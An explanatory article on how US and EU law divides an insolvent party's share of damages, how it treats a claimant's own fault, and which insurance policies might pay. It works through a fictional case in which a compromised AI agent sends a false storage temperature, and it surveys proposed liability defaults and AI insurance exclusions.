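The warehouse may prove that several companies were careless and still not recover its full loss if one of them can't pay. Suppose it is legally entitled to recover its whole $0.9m loss, and a jury assigns 40% of the fault to the carrier's vendor, 20% to the carrier, 30% to the grocer and 10% to the grocer's vendor. If the carrier's vendor is insolvent, someone else has to bear its $0.36m share.

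### Who bears an insolvent company's share

Lawyers call this division by percentage "comparative fault". Under several liability, each company owes only its own percentage of the loss. The warehouse collects $0.18m from the carrier, $0.27m from the grocer and $0.09m from the grocer's vendor. That totals $0.54m, and the warehouse bears the uncollected $0.36m itself.

Under joint and several liability, each responsible company owes the warehouse the whole $0.9m. The warehouse could collect all of it from the grocer's vendor, although that company was only 10% at fault. The grocer's vendor could then bring a claim for contribution to recover from the others whatever it paid beyond its share. The three solvent companies have 60% of the fault between them, so the carrier ultimately pays 20/60 of the bill, the grocer 30/60 and the grocer's vendor 10/60.

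| Company | Fault | Pays under several liability | Finally pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier's vendor (insolvent) | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| Carrier | 20% | $0.18m | $0.30m |
| Grocer | 30% | $0.27m | $0.45m |
| Grocer's vendor | 10% | $0.09m | $0.15m |
| **Warehouse collects** | | **$0.54m** | **$0.90m** |

Contribution isn't always divided by fault. The usual alternative, according to FindLaw, is equal shares. Each solvent company would then pay $0.30m, doubling the share of the grocer's vendor. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that modern US law mostly divides an insolvent party's share by fault. But in a 2020 asbestos case, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court kept equal shares for strictly liable defendants. In *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (2020), Chief Justice Saylor objected that the legislature had wanted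 to move to comparative shares. The makers of the agents could face the same question in a product liability case.

According to the law firm Kennedys, supporters of joint and several liability argue that leaving an innocent claimant unpaid is worse than overcharging a company that was partly to blame. The American Tort Reform Association objects in its position statement *Joint and Several Liability* that a defendant only 5% at fault can end up paying all the damages.

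Neither argument depends on who chose the insolvent company. The carrier hired that company as its vendor and could have asked for financial accounts or proof of insurance. The grocer, its vendor and the warehouse had no such opportunity. If each deployer had to cover its own vendor's unpaid share, the carrier would pay $0.54m, the grocer $0.27m and the grocer's vendor $0.09m. That seems fairer than either standard rule.

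### How US states and EU countries differ

The American Law Institute (2000), which publishes the *Restatements*, set out alternative "tracks" for these cases instead of a single rule. *Joint and Several Liability By State*, a chart by the law firm White and Williams, lists eight states and the District of Columbia with full joint and several liability, and eleven with several liability. The other states combine the two, often by making a company jointly liable only if its fault reaches a certain percentage.

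| State | Rule for a loss like the warehouse's | Warehouse collects |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York | Joint and several | $0.90m |
| Illinois | Joint and several for a company at least 25% at fault | $0.90m, if the grocer can pay |
| Texas | Joint and several only above 50% | $0.54m |
| New Jersey, Pennsylvania | Joint and several only from 60% | $0.54m |
| Georgia | Several | $0.54m |

A state can recognise a wide range of losses but limit who has to pay for them. New Jersey might recognise the warehouse's whole $0.9m loss but let it collect only $0.54m. New York would probably recognise only $0.6m, but the warehouse could collect that full amount.

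The warehouse might also meet the 60% threshold by having the carrier's and vendor's shares of fault combined. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 45% of the fault on an employer and 19% on its employee. The court added the two shares and made the employer jointly liable. The carrier and its vendor together have exactly 60%. If the warehouse showed that the vendor acted under the carrier's control and not as an independent contractor, it could collect the full $0.9m from the carrier.

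The attacker's share of the fault can matter more than the vendor's. Under the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a defendant can ask the court to include an unknown criminal, named as "John Doe", among those to whom the jury assigns fault. The defendant must raise this within 60 days of its first answer to the lawsuit. If the jury assigns the attacker 50% of the fault and halves everyone else's share, the warehouse collects only $0.27m, because neither the attacker nor the carrier's vendor pays. The *Restatement* recommends that a company that failed to protect someone from a specific crime also be liable for the criminal's share, but the Texas statute has no such rule.

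Texas also bars contribution claims against companies that settle, and the court subtracts the settlement amount from what the claimant can still recover. If the other defendants are jointly liable, a low early settlement by the grocer could leave them paying part of the grocer's share. Contracts can also change the final division, because any right to indemnity overrides the statute.

Some states reallocate an unpaid share of the damages after the trial. In Connecticut, the claimant must first try in good faith to collect, and can then ask the court to reallocate whatever can't be collected, according to Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023). Pullman & Comley's *Apportioning Fault in Business Tort Actions* notes that the state's apportionment statute covers injury, death and property damage. Some of the warehouse's lost business might therefore fall under a different rule than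 its spoiled stock.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Apportionment of Damages* also provides for reallocation, but the state's Supreme Court has restricted it. Foley Mansfield's *Minnesota Supreme Court Confirms Reallocation of Damages* reports that a company that is only severally liable can't be made to pay more than its own share. With nobody above Minnesota's 50% threshold, the warehouse would generally gain nothing from reallocation. The statute's separate rule for products moves an unpaid share to other companies in the same chain of manufacture and distribution, which might include the developer of the booking agent's model.

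EU countries set their own rules for negligence claims, though the Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers jointly liable to injured people. Germany and Italy generally hold everyone responsible for the same damage jointly liable. In Germany, the solvent companies must split an insolvent company's share. German law divides the loss equally among the companies unless there is a reason to divide it differently, and Italian law presumes equal fault in case of doubt. If nobody could reconstruct what the agents did, the grocer's vendor might therefore pay as much as the carrier.

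### If the warehouse was also at fault

Now suppose the jury finds the warehouse 20% at fault because its storage agent accepted a setting of 12°C. The other companies share the remaining 80% in the same proportions as before, so the insolvent vendor has 32%, the carrier 16%, the grocer 24% and the grocer's vendor 8%.

| Rule | Warehouse collects | Warehouse bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, reduced by the warehouse's fault | $0.72m | $0.18m |
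| Everyone at fault shares the shortfall, including the warehouse | $0.64m | $0.26m |
| Several | $0.43m | $0.47m |
| Any fault defeats the claim | $0 | $0.90m |

In an article on California law, Zavos argued that everyone at fault should share the shortfall. If a careless claimant and a careless defendant both had the bad luck to deal with an insolvent company, it is hard to see why only the defendant should cover the shortfall. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), a California appeals court upheld a judgment that divided an insolvent defendant's shortfall this way, with two thirds falling on a plaintiff who was 20% at fault and one third on a defendant who was 10% at fault.

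Small changes in the percentages of fault can have large effects. In Texas, the warehouse would still collect $0.27m if it were exactly 50% at fault, but nothing if it were more than 50% at fault. In Washington State, defendants are generally jointly liable only if the claimant was not at fault at all. In Maryland and Virginia, joint and several liability would not help a warehouse that was even slightly at fault.

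Nguyen and colleagues tested how people choose these percentages when AI is involved. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in short written cases and divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the system's user and the AI itself. About 36% blamed the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Much of this shift came from scaling up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 27% the victim or the user received more than scaling would explain.

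In one case similar to the warehouse's, an AI system deleted files, and the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants assigned the victim about 41% of the fault on average. A warehouse that ignored advice to set a temperature limit should expect the defence to argue that it, too, was partly at fault.

Participants rarely changed their answers to avoid a harsh legal rule. After they learned about a threshold and saw its effect on the payments, only 10 of 258 answers moved across it. Real juries hear evidence for days and argue with each other, so the exact figures may not apply to them. Still, the warehouse shouldn't rely on jurors to keep its share below 50% out of sympathy.

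Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for all companies and people who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. That would protect the warehouse if the vendor became insolvent, but not if jurors shifted the AI's share to the warehouse.

### Proposed default rules

Most proposals for dividing such losses draw on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and nobody spends money on more expensive ones.

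The cheapest precaution depends on how many companies are connected. If only the warehouse's own loss is considered, the warehouse is probably the least-cost avoider, because a temperature limit costs so little. But the limit protects nobody else. If the carrier's agent can reach 200 companies and each needs $1,000 of protection, they spend $200,000 in total, while the carrier could remove most of the danger at its source for $30,000 a year.

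*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies Calabresi's argument to AI agents. Users often can't judge whether an agent is defective and can't change how it works, which favours placing the loss on the provider. But providers can't foresee every use, so Gabison and Xian recommend that users and providers divide the risk by contract after lawmakers or courts have clarified who is liable by default. The default matters most for companies like the carrier and the warehouse, which have no contract to change it.

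**One option is to presume the delegating company responsible.** Srinivasan's presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent could also apply to the agent's deployer (here, the grocer). The presumed company would have a strong incentive to choose partners carefully and keep records. Gabison and Xian object that if only the coordinating agent's side is liable, the makers of the other agents have no incentive to improve them. Letting the presumed company claim contribution from those makers would mostly answer this objection.

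**The originating company could be strictly liable.** The carrier would pay because the attacker compromised its agent first, even if the company had been careful. It would have to weigh the whole expected harm when deciding how much to spend on security and whether to connect the agent at all. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a much narrower model law. It would make developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm, because victims can't see the evidence inside the developers' labs. For ordinary losses between businesses, strict liability, like an indemnity that applies regardless of fault, would give receiving companies less reason to check their messages, so a court would still need to reduce the awards of those that failed to check.

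**Each company would be responsible for what its agent accepts and what it sends.** This gives both senders and receivers a reason to take care. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a similar separation between an AI system's developer and its user. A court would judge the developer by the system's characteristics at deployment, and the user by what they did in light of those characteristics. But dividing responsibility this way requires a court to measure each company's contribution, which is expensive. Gabison and Xian expect courts to fall back on joint and several liability when they can't separate the causes, although statutes in many US states would prevent this.

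**One option is to treat the group of agents as one entity.** *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), compares a group of agents to a company, which is liable as a whole even if no single employee is to blame. The comparison is meant for large future networks of agents. A company has assets, but three agents that exchanged messages for two minutes have none, so the idea needs a fund. The paper suggests requiring agents to deposit a bond before they accept risky tasks. If an agent misbehaves, its bond could go to the injured party or an insurance pool. Members of the group would have a reason to monitor each other, but careful companies would also pay for careless ones.

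| Default rule | If records are missing | Small vendors | Open-source agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating company presumed responsible | It probably pays, because it can't rebut the presumption | Could owe far more than they earn | Volunteer developers make poor defendants, so the deployer would have to answer |
| Originating company strictly liable | The warehouse may be unable to prove where the attack began | Safe unless they run the agent themselves | The company running the agent pays |
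| Each company liable for its own boundary | A company without logs struggles to show that it took care | Owe only their own share | The deployer answers for what it let the agent do |
| Group treated as one entity | The warehouse only has to prove that the group caused the harm | Must contribute to the fund | The deployer contributes |

Holding each company responsible for its own boundary fits the fictional case best, because the carrier, the grocer and the warehouse could each have stopped the false temperature at a reasonable cost. It would work better with two more rules. A company that failed to keep its own records should have to prove that it wasn't at fault, which would address Srinivasan's point that a court can't apportion fault without a record of the handoffs. A deployer should also cover the unpaid share of a vendor it chose, so that small vendors don't have to pay for other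 companies' suppliers.

### Which insurance policies might pay

An insolvent vendor may still have liability insurance. In many US states, a claimant that wins a judgment against a company but can't collect it can claim against the company's insurer. If the vendor had a policy covering its $0.36m share, the warehouse could recover the full $0.9m even under several liability.

James Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, sorts some invented incidents by the type of policy they might fall under. An agent that leaks its login details causes a cyber loss. One that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person causes a loss under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. If two agents reveal confidential client information while working together, both types may apply. The fictional case involves even more types:

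| Loss or claim | Policy that might respond | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Grocer's false payments ($0.6m) | Crime or cyber | Low limits for fraud by deception |
| Grocer's investigation and notices ($0.3m) | Cyber | Whether this was a security failure under the policy |
| Grocer's and warehouse's lost business ($2m) | Cyber | Waiting periods, and whether the company chose to disconnect |
| Warehouse's spoiled stock ($0.4m) | Its property policy, or the general liability policy of a company it sues | Exclusions for losses caused by cyberattacks |
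| Shopper's illness ($20,000) | Grocer's general liability | AI exclusions |
| Claims against the vendors | Errors and omissions | AI exclusions and policy limits |

Whether insurance covers the false payments may depend on the policy's wording. Many policies cover a transfer that an employee made after being deceived by a fraudster. The grocer's insurer could argue that the fraudster deceived a piece of software, not an employee. Courts have already disagreed about simpler frauds. In 2016, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the energy company Apache because the fraudulent email was only one step towards payments that Apache's staff approved. In 2018, another federal appeals court made an insurer cover about $4.8m that the software company Medidata had wired after receiving fake emails.

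Insurance also affects who sues whom. If the warehouse's property insurer pays for the spoiled stock, the insurer can usually take over the warehouse's claim and pursue the carrier or the grocer. The warehouse might choose not to sue the grocer in order to keep it as a customer, but the insurer doesn't have that reason to hold back.

### AI exclusions and new cover

Insurers began to exclude AI risks more explicitly in 2025 and 2026. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harm such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including errors and omissions. It applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", so it could leave the grocer without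 cover for the loss even if the carrier's agent caused it. Berkley, AIG and Great American asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions in 2025, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time.

Such an exclusion can leave an ordinary claim uninsured. A grocer's general liability policy normally covers food poisoning, but if it excludes harm arising from generative AI, the insurer may refuse to pay because an AI agent set the storage temperature. A company should check all its policies before it connects an agent, and ask its partners what theirs exclude.

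Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that counts certain AI-related attacks as security failures. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London to cover losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, tests them against its own standard before offering cover.

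Tomašev and colleagues hope that insurers will make agents safer by charging more for risky ones and refusing to cover the riskiest. Insurers would need to tell safe agents from risky ones, and Li points out that sparse records and unpredictable behaviour make the risk hard to price. For now, premiums probably reflect a company's general security more than how its agent would respond to a false instruction.

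### When one failure hits many insured companies

Insurers can predict their total losses fairly well if their customers' accidents are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1m to a compromised agent. It expects to pay $10m a year. If the incidents are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 incidents ($3.1m), so the insurer will rarely pay more than $20m.

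Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model and that a single attack works on all of them or none. The expected cost is still $10m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other, so it needs access to $1bn to cover its claims. Real portfolios fall between these extremes. Agents from different vendors may share a model, a protocol library or a cloud provider, and the insurer may not know which.

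Insurers faced a version of this problem in the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix, a company that analyses cloud risk, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4bn, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. Insurers can reduce their exposure to such events by setting lower coverage limits for widespread incidents or by buying insurance of their own. They can also ask which model each customer's agent uses and avoid covering too many customers that depend on the same one. A customer that can switch to a second model might then get better terms.

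### What the NotPetya rulings decided

Insurers have also tried to avoid paying for widespread cyber losses by treating them as acts of war. In June 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The US and other governments linked the attackers to Russia's military. The malware spread to companies around the world, including the drug maker Merck, where it infected about 40,000 computers. Merck estimated its loss at $1.4bn and claimed on its property policies, which covered damage to data and software. Several insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

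A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required some connection to military action, and that a cyberattack through accounting software on a company outside any conflict had no such connection. It assumed for the sake of argument that Russia was behind the attack, so the insurers didn't lose for lack of proof about the attacker. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court decided the case. The food company Mondelez had sued its insurer over a similar refusal to pay and settled in 2022.

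The courts were interpreting an old exclusion in property policies under New Jersey law. A war exclusion might still apply to other cyberattacks, and insurers have since changed their wording. From March 2023, Lloyd's required the insurers in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, at least those that significantly impair a country's ability to function.

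The attack in the fictional case looks like ordinary theft, so a war exclusion shouldn't matter. It could matter if a state-backed group compromised an agent that thousands of companies use, as the NotPetya attackers did with the accounting software. An insurer relying on one of the newer exclusions would generally have to prove that a state was responsible, which can take months. Meanwhile, the grocer might have to pay for its investigation and replace its lost $0.6m without knowing whether its insurer will reimburse it.
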